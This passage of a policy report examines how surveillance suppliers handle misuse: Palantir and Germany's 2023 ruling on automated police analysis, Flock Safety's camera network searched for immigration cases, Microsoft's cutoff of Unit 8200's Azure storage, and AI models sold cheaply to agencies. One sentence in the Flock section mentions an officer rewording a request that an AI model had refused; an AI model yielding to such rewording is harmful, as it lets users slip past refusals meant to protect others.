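Keeping customers' data separate does not stop a company from selling the same design to several of them. ICE's case-management system and Hesse's police platform both run on Gotham. If Palantir finds a better way to merge identities or rank addresses for one customer, it can offer that method to another without transferring any records. A police force that wanted its own version of ELITE would need address data and a mapping of its files, but much of the design work would already be done. I have seen no evidence that Palantir has sold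 ELITE to anyone else.

EFF mainly objects to what happens inside one customer's account. If an agent can search many databases through one screen, it makes little difference to the person being searched whether the data sits in one place, so Palantir's denial of a "master database" does not address the objection. EFF also argues that the danger begins when the government pools records and uses them for purposes unrelated to those it collected them for. Palantir can fairly reply that the government made that decision.

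Good software can make a legal limit easier to enforce, if the agency wants to enforce it. This is a stronger defence of Palantir than the one the company usually gives. The Medicaid data was shared as an ordinary file in a chat and ended up on the computers of at least six people. On a platform that logs each search and controls access to each record, ICE could have seen who had opened the data and withdrawn their access in one step.

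The company also says it does more than the law requires. In a letter to EFF, Palantir (2026) called its legal duties "the floor" for its own assessment of risks, and gave the example of building humanitarian law into its defence software without a customer asking for it. ICE sent Palantir the January file after a court had restricted what ICE could receive. Anyone at the company who opened the file would have had reason to ask questions, but a processor that follows instructions does not need to ask where the data came from. NYU's centre argues that the company must therefore investigate how customers use its tools.

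### The German ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has examined the same software and set a stricter rule. Its judgment of 16 February 2023, *Automated data analysis*, concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. GFF, a civil liberties group, had challenged the Hesse law with several partner organisations.

Hesse bought Gotham in 2017 and named it hessenDATA. The state parliament did not pass a law for it until 2018, and the court described that law as a framework for police activities "already established in practice". Hesse wanted the software because police in several states had failed to connect the ten murders committed by a neo-Nazi group, the NSU, between 2000 and 2007. It argued that scattered files hid such connections.

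The platform drew on three police databases: criminal records, files kept to prevent future crimes, and a case-management system covering every kind of proceeding. It also used phone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. By the end of 2022 it had 2,099 authorised users, who used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of those cases, the police were averting a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary, meant to prevent crimes, and the court ruled on the power that allowed this precautionary use.

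German law already had two tests for reusing police data. Police may reuse data for its original purpose if the same authority uses it for the same task and to protect the same interests, such as life or property. They may then treat it as a lead without new suspicion. For a new purpose, judges ask whether the constitution would let police collect the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. If police tapping a suspected trafficker's phone hear about a stolen bicycle, they may not use the recording to look for it, because they could not have tapped a phone to find a bicycle. If they hear concrete signs of a planned murder, they may act on them.

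Using data that another authority collected always counts as reuse for a new purpose. The police must therefore label each record with its origin so that the software can apply the right test. Information obtained by bugging a home or hacking a device is subject to even stricter conditions.

The judges held that these tests alone were not enough for Gotham. Purpose limitation developed when people compared records themselves, and their limited time restricted what they could find. Software removes that limit and can combine scattered records into a nearly full profile of a person. The court therefore treated automated analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection, one that needed its own justification.

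The justification police need depends on what the law lets the software do. If the analysis could seriously intrude on people's lives, police may use it only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty. If it finds only what officers could have found more slowly by hand, the ordinary purpose tests can be enough. A legislature can therefore limit the data and methods police may use in order to give them an easier threshold, or keep both broad and accept a strict one.

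The Hesse and Hamburg laws set almost no limits on which data the police could analyse or how, and allowed precautionary searches without an identifiable danger. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court judged the laws by what they allowed, including through future technology, so the states could not defend them by showing that no one had software capable of everything they permitted. This matters for a product whose supplier keeps adding functions. The court struck down the Hamburg provision, which nobody had used yet, and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own.

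The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) restricted precautionary analyses by the Hesse police until Hesse passed a new law. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. They had to justify each search in writing and leave out data from phone tapping, undercover agents and similarly intrusive methods. In the new law, parliament itself had to set the basic limits on data and methods. It could leave the details to the police, who would have to publish them.

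The court accepted that automated analysis can be lawful and useful, and it did not rule on Palantir as a supplier. It also did not decide whether Hesse had respected purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail.

Hesse amended its law in the summer of 2023 and kept the software. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would create a legal basis for the state's analysis system, VeRA, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported. Bavaria had contracted with Palantir for VeRA in 2022, and its new law took effect in August 2024. GFF filed a constitutional complaint against that law in July 2025, arguing that it still lets the police analyse the data of people who have done nothing wrong.

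Baden-Württemberg's police signed with Palantir in March 2025, and parliament passed the law permitting the analysis in November. In all three states the purchase came before the legislation, by as much as two years in Bavaria. Members of parliament who wanted to limit the data or use simpler methods were therefore arguing against a system the state had already agreed to pay for.

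## Flock Safety: local police cameras searched for immigration cases

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells access to a shared pool of data, whereas Palantir sells the same software to customers who keep their data separate. Flock's cameras photograph passing cars in 49 American states, and a police force that installs a few of them can also search those of thousands of other forces. A town might want the cameras to find stolen cars, and an officer a thousand miles away might then search them for someone ICE wants to deport. Both searches use the same software and database and differ only in purpose. Flock is therefore a direct test of whether a limit on purpose can hold when local police and federal immigration officers share one system, as they did for part of 2025.

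### How the network works

Software converts each photograph into text describing the car, such as its plate, make, colour or roof rack, and stores it in Flock's central database. An officer can enter a plate, usually without a warrant, and see when and where cameras recorded it.

Flock says the customer owns this data. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), each customer's administrator can keep it private or share it with chosen agencies, every agency within a set radius, or the whole state. The administrator can also join National Lookup, whose members can search one another's cameras for a complete plate number.

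An officer must give a reason before every search. Flock copies that reason, along with the officer's agency and the plate, into the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. The log does not include the results, and it does not show whether an officer later emailed a sighting to ICE, which has Palantir's software for combining such leads.

### What officers typed

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* drew on a search log from the police in Danville, Illinois, which anonymous researchers had obtained through a public records request. ICE had no contract with Flock, but the log contained more than 4,000 searches by state and local police that appeared to be for federal agencies or to concern immigration. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE", "illegal immigration" and "ICE+ERO" (ERO is ICE's deportation division).

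One town's log can give a national picture, because a nationwide search is recorded in the log of every agency it reaches. The Danville figure covers 1 June 2024 to 5 May 2025, according to Reason, and could be too high or too low. An officer who typed "ICE" may have been helping ICE's criminal investigators with a drugs case. The count also leaves out immigration searches for which officers typed only "investigation", and those that did not reach Danville.

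For *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) asked 48 agencies in Washington state for their logs and sharing settings and received records from 35. State law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. Even so, someone at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches across 89 networks with the reason "ICE". Police in other states had searched Washington cameras thousands of times for reasons such as "immigration" and "criminal alien". Olympia and Mount Vernon, which shared only with other Washington agencies, had no such searches in their logs.

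Five cities refused to release the logs of outside searches. They argued that the logs were not public records because their police had never reviewed them, which meant that nobody in those cities was checking how outsiders used the cameras.

Local rules did not necessarily bind outside police either. The 74's *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown* reports that police from other states searched a school district's cameras in Alvin, Texas, for immigration purposes, even though the district's settings suggest that its own officers could not.

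### Border Patrol as a user

In August 2025 journalists in Colorado discovered that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was searching the network directly. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* describes logs from three police departments that show the extent of CBP's searches. One of the departments had not known it was sharing data with CBP. Flock had given the agency a free trial, or "pilot", from 9 May to 24 August. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's criminal investigation arm, also had a pilot that spring and ran nearly 200 searches, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden reported by 404 Media.

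Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had published a defence of the company on 19 June, while CBP's pilot was running. He wrote that cooperation with federal agencies was "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision", and did not mention the pilot. Langley (2025) admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* on 25 August that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate, and that Flock had not given federal users separate permissions, which would have helped local agencies follow their own laws. He said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl.

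Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, searched the cameras of at least ten Washington police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. Renton's sharing report listed no federal agency, but the log shows that Border Patrol searched the city's cameras on 23 June and gave the reason as "usbp", the agency's initials. Renton may have enabled National Lookup without realising that this gave Border Patrol access, but the records do not confirm this. In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety said the study contained "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" and that the researchers had not contacted the company.

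Since 2024, Illinois law has barred operators of plate readers from sharing data for immigration or abortion enforcement. The Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, began an audit in June 2025 after a Texas sheriff's office ran a nationwide search for a woman, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Flock and the sheriff said she was a missing person whose family feared for her safety. Reporting in October showed that law enforcement had considered charging her. The stated reason was truthful, but it did not show whether the search was a welfare check or a criminal inquiry.

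The audit sampled 12 local agencies, according to WAND, a local television station. In August Giannoulias announced that CBP had had access to Illinois data, and he ordered Flock to end that access. The Associated Press noted, in a story carried by Capitol Fax (2025), that he did not say the agency was looking for immigrants, and the data may have been used in trafficking cases. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide. A supplier that connects every town can end a use everywhere at once, as well as spread one quickly.

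A few weeks later, the audit found that police in Forest Park, Illinois, had shared license plate data with CBP through a system from another supplier, Motorola, as reported in Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

California bars its police from sharing license plate data with agencies outside the state. Flock switched off National Lookup there in March 2025 but left existing one-to-one sharing with other states in place until November. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* found that California police illegally shared data with outside agencies, which then ran searches for ICE.

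### What Flock changed, and whether it worked

The table follows Flock Safety's own chronology in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026). The last row comes from *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

| Date | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2024 | Outside agencies must attest that they will follow Illinois law | Illinois data |
| March 2025 | No National Lookup | California |
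| June 2025 | Automatic block on searches whose reason mentions immigration or reproductive health | Illinois and Colorado, later other states |
| July 2025 | Administrators can require case numbers and set a fixed list of reasons | Optional, but case numbers compulsory in Virginia |
| August 2025 | End of federal pilots; federal agencies lose statewide and national searches | Nationwide |
| November 2025 | Any agency can turn on the blocks | Optional |
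| December 2025 | Officers must select an offence type; Flock masks sensitive fields in logs | Nationwide |
| January 2026 | One switch turns off all federal sharing | Optional |
| August 2026 | Compulsory case codes and misuse detection, seven-day storage, and a choice of offences outsiders may search for | Promised by 1 January 2027 |

The attestation did not stop immigration searches. It was in place for most or all of the period the Danville log covers. Flock said it introduced the blocked terms after finding that outside agencies were still searching Illinois data for forbidden reasons.

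The block depends on the reason the officer types, so it stops officers who are honest or unaware of the law, but others can type something vaguer, much as the officer in the invented county could reword a request that an AI model had refused. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, published by HaveIBeenFlocked, an activist site that collects the logs, counts hundreds of thousands of entries that say only "inv", "sus" or "test". If an Illinois log no longer contains the word "immigration", the searches may have stopped or the officers may have changed their wording. Flock does not log a blocked search for the owner of the protected cameras, so the owner cannot tell whether the same officer tried again with another reason.

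Removing federal agencies from the national search left another gap, because state police could still search for immigration cases. In January 2026 police from Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission ran 38 searches with immigration reasons, each across more than 5,000 networks. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes the log of Ball State University in Indiana, where the searches appear. Florida's governor had enrolled nearly 800 of the commission's officers in a federal programme that gives local police some immigration powers, but Flock's software treated them as ordinary state police. Flock replied that it blocks such searches where the law forbids them and leaves the choice to customers elsewhere. The log is consistent with this and also shows how many towns had not opted out.

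Officers get camera alerts without running a search, so alerts bypass the reason field. Flock's cameras compare passing plates with lists of wanted vehicles, and many forces use the FBI's list. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one widely used list targets immigrants on ICE's behalf.

A small force cannot realistically check the logs by hand. HaveIBeenFlocked estimates that a town that shares nationwide would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. At a minute per search, that would take more than 60 full-time staff. The logs are also becoming less informative. Flock says it masks details to protect officers and active investigations, a reasonable concern because a published plate could warn a suspect. But 404 Media reports that authorities have also advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for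 searches, and El Cajon, California, released a log with every reason and plate blacked out, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026).

Audits have worked better against personal misuse. In August 2026 police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of misusing the system, including by looking up friends and family, after Flock's audit function alerted the department. A department can check its own officers' searches against its case files, but it cannot do the same for searches by officers in another state.

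Compulsory case codes would not by themselves stop immigration searches, because an immigration case can have a case number too. If each town can choose which offences outsiders may search for, it can block immigration searches more directly, provided officers select the true offence. Shorter storage works even if officers are dishonest, because most of the data will be gone after seven days. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras, called the August package "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for, without a judge.

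### Who should decide

Langley argues that a company of about 1,500 people should not decide which laws police enforce. Some states require local police to help with immigration enforcement, others forbid it, and voters can change those rules. Police forces want to share camera data widely because suspects and missing people move between jurisdictions. Flock cites a case in Taylor, Michigan, where local police and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency, used its cameras to arrest seven people over online child sex trafficking. HSI has since moved most of its investigators to deportation work, so a town that cuts off HSI's access to protect immigrants may also lose its help against traffickers.

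The weak point in Langley's argument is that a town's decision covers only its own officers. Once the town joins the national network, an agency with different rules can search its cameras. Flock also has more control than it has sometimes suggested. According to Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Langley was asked several years ago whether police could use the system for immigration, and answered that where it was legal "we would not be in a position to stop them". Flock has since blocked search terms state by state and removed federal agencies from the national search. Stanley (2025) also reports that Flock's default contract with police gives the company a licence to share their data.

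*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared Flock with five other state surveillance systems, including Chinese and Russian ones, and found that fragmented systems spread accountability so thinly that they escape oversight. The study is qualitative and relies on public documents, but its finding fits what happened in 2025, when Flock said its customers were responsible, some customers said they had not known about the immigration searches, and ICE had no contract with Flock.

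### Cancellations and lawsuits

Many towns have stopped trying to set limits and removed the cameras. Secure Justice, a campaign group, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Flock says new city contracts have outnumbered losses by about ten to one this year. The group had counted 165 cancellations for 2026, so that ratio would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months. Flock has not published a figure. On 2 December it cut 391 jobs, 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than it expected (ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026)).

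Flock cameras sometimes stay on after a customer cancels its contract. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* that some police departments have unplugged or taken down the cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to remove them.

By August 2026 Flock had faced 23 federal lawsuits (Law Street Media, *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*), and other plaintiffs had sued cities instead. In October the ACLU's local branch and a group that works with immigrants asked a state judge to end San Diego's contracts (Daylight San Diego, *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego*, 2026). The same month a Georgia man filed a proposed class action on behalf of people whose cars police had looked up without recording an investigative reason. He says deputies tracked him for months while he was suing their sheriff (Torpey, *Georgia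 Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*, 2026).

A class action reported on 3 December targets Flock's own role in immigration searches. It alleges that Flock let federal and out-of-state agencies search California plate data in violation of state law (Richards, 2026, *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*). Flock has argued that its customers own the data and decide who sees it, and the case could show whether that defence protects the company when the sharing is illegal.

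## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a provider enforces its own terms

Like Flock, Microsoft treats the data on its servers as its customers' own, and it will not open their files even to investigate misuse. In September 2025 it nevertheless cut off part of its service to the Israeli Ministry of Defense, after journalists reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Israeli reporters said the cutoff was the first time a large American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel.

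### From suspects' calls to everyone's

The main account is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Israeli site Local Call, published on 6 August 2025. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked Microsoft documents. They found that Unit 8200's own servers could store only the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit, where it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and its staff spoke of "a million calls an hour".

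Sariel's reasoning went back to a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. He concluded that watching suspects was not enough if nobody could tell in advance who would attack. Several sources said the recordings had saved Israeli lives. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said the army also used the archive to find "the excuse" to arrest someone when it lacked a good enough reason. Three sources also said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. If these accounts are right, function creep happened inside a single agency, once it had enough storage to stop choosing whom to record.

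By July 2025 the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. It is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had not known of any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes. The army said it acted under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. After publication, the army added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own statement three months earlier that it sold the ministry cloud services.

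### Two reviews of the same customer

That earlier statement followed protests by Microsoft employees and press reports about the Israeli military's use of Azure. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see software running on a customer's own machines or the ministry's contracts with other cloud companies. The recordings that the journalists described three months later were on Microsoft's servers, so neither limit applied to them.

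On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations, and said that its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that it had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions. It gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use had complied with the terms, but has not published their answer.

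The investigators read financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages. They never opened the ministry's files.

### What a cloud provider can see

Suppose a defence ministry stores 8,000 terabytes of files in a Microsoft data centre abroad and pays for speech-to-text software. Its bills would look the same whether the files were intercepted phone calls or training videos that needed subtitles. To learn which, Microsoft would have to open a file or find someone who knew.

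Smith wrote that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". A hospital or a newspaper has good reason to want such commitments from the company that stores its files, but in a case like this one, the commitments leave the evidence with the customer under suspicion. Anthropic, too, can see little of what the military does with its models.

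One intelligence source told the journalists that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had learned that the unit was out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. If the source is right, the interviews in the spring of 2025 either missed those managers or failed to get them to say what they knew.

Microsoft's head office seems to have had a similar suspicion. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that a team from the company had gone to Israel to examine sales to the ministry. The team was looking into a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Azure. Microsoft Israel's general manager, Alon Haimovich, and several managers in the governance department left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary. Microsoft's announcement,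 quoted by The National (2026), said that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth.

Investors and human rights groups have concluded that Microsoft's internal checks do not work. IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice centre in Seattle, points out in a shareholder proposal that the Guardian, not Microsoft's own human rights checks, identified the misuse. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from a think tank on business and human rights, goes further and says that outside journalism triggered the company's action, not criticism or whistle-blowing by its staff. This is only partly right, because the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Employees did raise the alarm, but it led to action through a newspaper rather than through Microsoft's internal channels.

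### The campaign inside the company

Other employees had been protesting openly for more than a year through No Azure for Apartheid, a group that wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's developer conference, and in August protesters occupied Smith's office. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that a dozen employees were fired or arrested after the protests. In July, 60 investors who together held $80 million in shares had asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI.

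The campaign made the subject hard for Microsoft to ignore, which helps explain why the company carried out the spring review. But it did not give Microsoft the facts it needed for a decision. It also failed to persuade most shareholders, who in December 2025 rejected a proposal that the company assess whether its human rights checks were effective (The National, 2026).

### Where the recordings went

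The recordings had probably been moved by the time Microsoft acted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, drawing on the Guardian, describes up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Dutch data centre before they were hastily moved. The transfer was in early August, around the time the investigation appeared and some seven weeks before the cut-off. Unit 8200 planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's sources, quoted by GeekWire. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the Guardian's questions about it. Israeli military officials told The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* that the unit had backed everything up and lost nothing.

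The officials had an interest in playing down the damage, but Microsoft has not contradicted them. Microsoft noted in its final account that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor. Microsoft withdrew its service, but nothing in the public record suggests that the surveillance stopped.

Most of the business continued as well. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* still listed software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services, including language translation, among the things it provides to the ministry. Translation shows how difficult the line is to draw, because the same software can translate a supplier's invoice or an intercepted call, and Microsoft sees neither. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Yotam Berger (2025), a legal scholar at Stanford, asks whether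 Microsoft should also worry about Word and Excel if it objects to the surveillance programme itself.

### What Microsoft published in 2026

In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the factual findings of the Covington review. On 7 May 2026 five campaign groups, including Amnesty International and EFF, wrote to its leadership asking it to do so. The June summary's only findings were the two that Smith had named in September, storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft did not specify which elements of the Guardian's reporting it had confirmed, how long the use had lasted or which employees had known about it.

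The summary is more informative about what Microsoft will change:

- It will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them.
- It will review how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States.
- It will check from time to time whether its usage policies still fit a project that has grown or a conflict that has broken out.
- It will train staff on those policies.
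- It has opened a channel through which employees can report concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish.

The review of clearances may matter most, because an employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell head office. Microsoft does not explain why it needs the review. None of the five measures lets Microsoft look at customers' files, so it will still depend on someone reporting misuse.

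A regulator might be able to examine what Microsoft will not. In December 2026, two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint in the Netherlands, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). They say evidence from a whistleblower links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

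### The same rule and ICE

Smith wrote in September 2025 that Microsoft had applied its ban on mass surveillance "in every country around the world". Five months later the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, again from leaked files, on the company's work for ICE. Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples* reports that ICE held 400 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in July 2025 and almost 1,400 in January 2026. ICE was also using Azure AI Video Indexer and Azure Vision, products that can pick out faces, words and objects in recordings and images.

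The files do not show what ICE stores. The agency's budget and workforce grew fast over the same months, so some of the increase may be ordinary office data. ICE would not discuss particular tools. In a statement that Singh (2026) reported for Reuters, Microsoft said it supplies ICE with "productivity and collaboration tools" through partner companies. It said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and added, "we do not believe ICE is engaged in such activity".

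Microsoft did not explain the basis for that belief. It had been equally confident about the Israeli ministry in May 2025, and changed its position four months later because journalists had better information. Its answers to its own staff also changed. In December 2025 it reportedly told employees that it had no current contracts that "support immigration enforcement". The following month it confirmed that it had contracts with ICE and DHS, but none for AI services "tied specifically to enforcement activities". Both statements could be true of a general-purpose product, because a video-search tool that ICE buys for the whole agency is not tied to any particular activity.

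Microsoft also has not said in these statements what counts as mass surveillance. Recording a whole population's phone calls clearly does. A map of possible deportation targets drawn from government records, such as Palantir's ELITE app for ICE, is harder to classify, and Microsoft could reasonably argue that Congress and the courts should decide. It did call on both, and on the executive branch, to draw "clear legal lines" for law enforcement's use of new technology. It had described its own role differently in the Israel case, when Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers.

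Employees noticed the resemblance before the leak. In 2018, ITPro's *Microsoft staff urge Satya Nadella to end ICE contract* reported that more than 100 of them had signed a letter against a $19.4 million ICE contract. Microsoft workers who campaign over Israel have since extended their demands to ICE, according to PC Gamer.

### Why Microsoft could act

Microsoft was free to act on the leaked evidence because the ministry was an ordinary commercial customer under its standard terms. In 2021, Amazon and Google beat Microsoft to win Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud contract. Globes writes that the two winners are believed to have accepted terms that let the government collect data more freely and make it hard for them to cancel. If that is true, the same discovery at Amazon might not lead to the same result. EFF asked Amazon about its work for Israel and received no acknowledgement.

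Losing the tender also left Microsoft exposed to European law. Amazon and Google had promised data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators, while much of the data Microsoft held was in the Netherlands. Unit 8200 went ahead with Microsoft despite a 2022 warning from Israel's Justice Ministry that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

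Microsoft could also bear the cost. In 2023 it expected the partnership with the unit to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a modest sum for a company of its size, and it could switch off some subscriptions and keep the rest of the ministry's business.

Because the unit could go to another supplier, Microsoft could withdraw services without being accused of depriving an army at war of intelligence, but its decision also had less effect on the surveillance. A sole supplier could have done much more to stop the surveillance, but would have faced far greater pressure not to. Berger expects that, if such decisions become common, security agencies will avoid companies that can cut them off, and suggests that American lawmakers might consider giving the federal government a say in these decisions.

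Depending on a customer probably makes a provider less willing to enforce its terms. Haimovich got his job partly because Microsoft wanted to keep and expand its government business in Israel, Globes reports, and head office suspected his subsidiary of concealing what the ministry did. This evidence comes from unnamed sources and concerns one office. Still, a supplier that earned most of its money from one ministry would have the subsidiary's incentives throughout the company, with no distant head office to send investigators. The ICE case does not settle the question, because nobody has produced evidence about the agency's files comparable to the leaks about Unit 8200.

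The Israeli ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Israeli defence units are estimated to have moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which leaves Microsoft's terms applying mainly to desktop software.

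## General-purpose models at police and immigration agencies

Microsoft knew that the Israeli ministry was its customer, but a company that makes a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, may not know which agencies use it, because other firms resell the model or build it into their own products. The US government has also made these models so cheap that an agency can get one before deciding how to use it.

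### How one model reaches many agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025 it added Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to the catalogue agencies order from. That month it also announced deals for ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025) and Claude at $1 for all three branches of government (GSA, 2025), while Google asked $0.47 per agency, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. GSA also opened USAi, a website where federal staff could compare several companies' models, at first without charge.

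An agency that wants new software normally has to request money and explain why it needs the product. Someone can later compare that recorded purpose with the actual use. A $1 licence for all staff makes the request unnecessary.

The two largest deals, for ChatGPT and Claude, are no longer nearly free. GSA's *Buy SI* price list, updated on 25 November 2026, gives a 50% discount on ChatGPT until December 2028 and 40% on Claude until January 2029 ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's current term for AI). Agencies pay for the text they process, and USAi now charges a platform fee plus the cost of use. Gemini and xAI's Grok will still cost less than a dollar per agency until early 2027. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies had been struggling with their dependence on promotional prices.

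The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals are also open to state, local and tribal governments, so a county sheriff can buy the same model at the same discount as ICE. About 500 federal, state and local bodies already use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026).

Agencies can also rent models from a cloud company. Amazon and Google resell Claude with security approval for sensitive unclassified government work, and Microsoft resells OpenAI's models.

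Other officers use a model they did not choose. Axon, which sells body cameras to police, launched Draft One in 2024. It uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports from audio recordings of incidents. ICE sorts tips from the public with a language model inside Palantir's software. DHS's inventory entry for that tool, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, lists Palantir as the vendor but does not name the model's maker, so an outsider cannot tell whose usage policy applies.

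### What the companies forbid

Formally, a provider's rules apply to the use of its model through all these channels. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers people who get Claude through cloud companies and resellers, and the end users of products that contain it. If the model were Claude, the policy would bind an ICE analyst who reads a summary in Palantir's software, though she may never have seen the policy.

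The table below sets out the published rules of six companies. The companies revise them often, Anthropic about once a year, so some may be out of date.

| Company and version | Watching and tracking people | Faces and other biometrics | Predicting crime and deciding cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No tracking of someone's location or communications without consent | No facial recognition | No predictive policing; no parole or sentencing decisions |
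| OpenAI, October 2025 | No monitoring or profiling with private data without authorisation | No real-time identification in public for police; no face databases without consent | No crime prediction from profiling alone; human review of migration and police decisions |
| Google, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No use of biometrics without the consent the law requires | Human supervision of decisions that seriously harm someone's rights |
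| Microsoft, 2025 | No ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking without valid consent | No facial recognition by or for US police departments | Human oversight of decisions that affect someone's legal position |
| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | Private information only where the law allows its use | Same rule | No unlawful discrimination in essential services |
| xAI, January 2025 | No violation of a person's privacy | Same rule | No high-stakes automated decisions about legal rights |

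According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the November 2026 version of the policy mostly clarifies earlier rules and draws on new patterns of misuse, including in surveillance. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that the clarification allows a client or legal department to hold a product team to the explicit wording.

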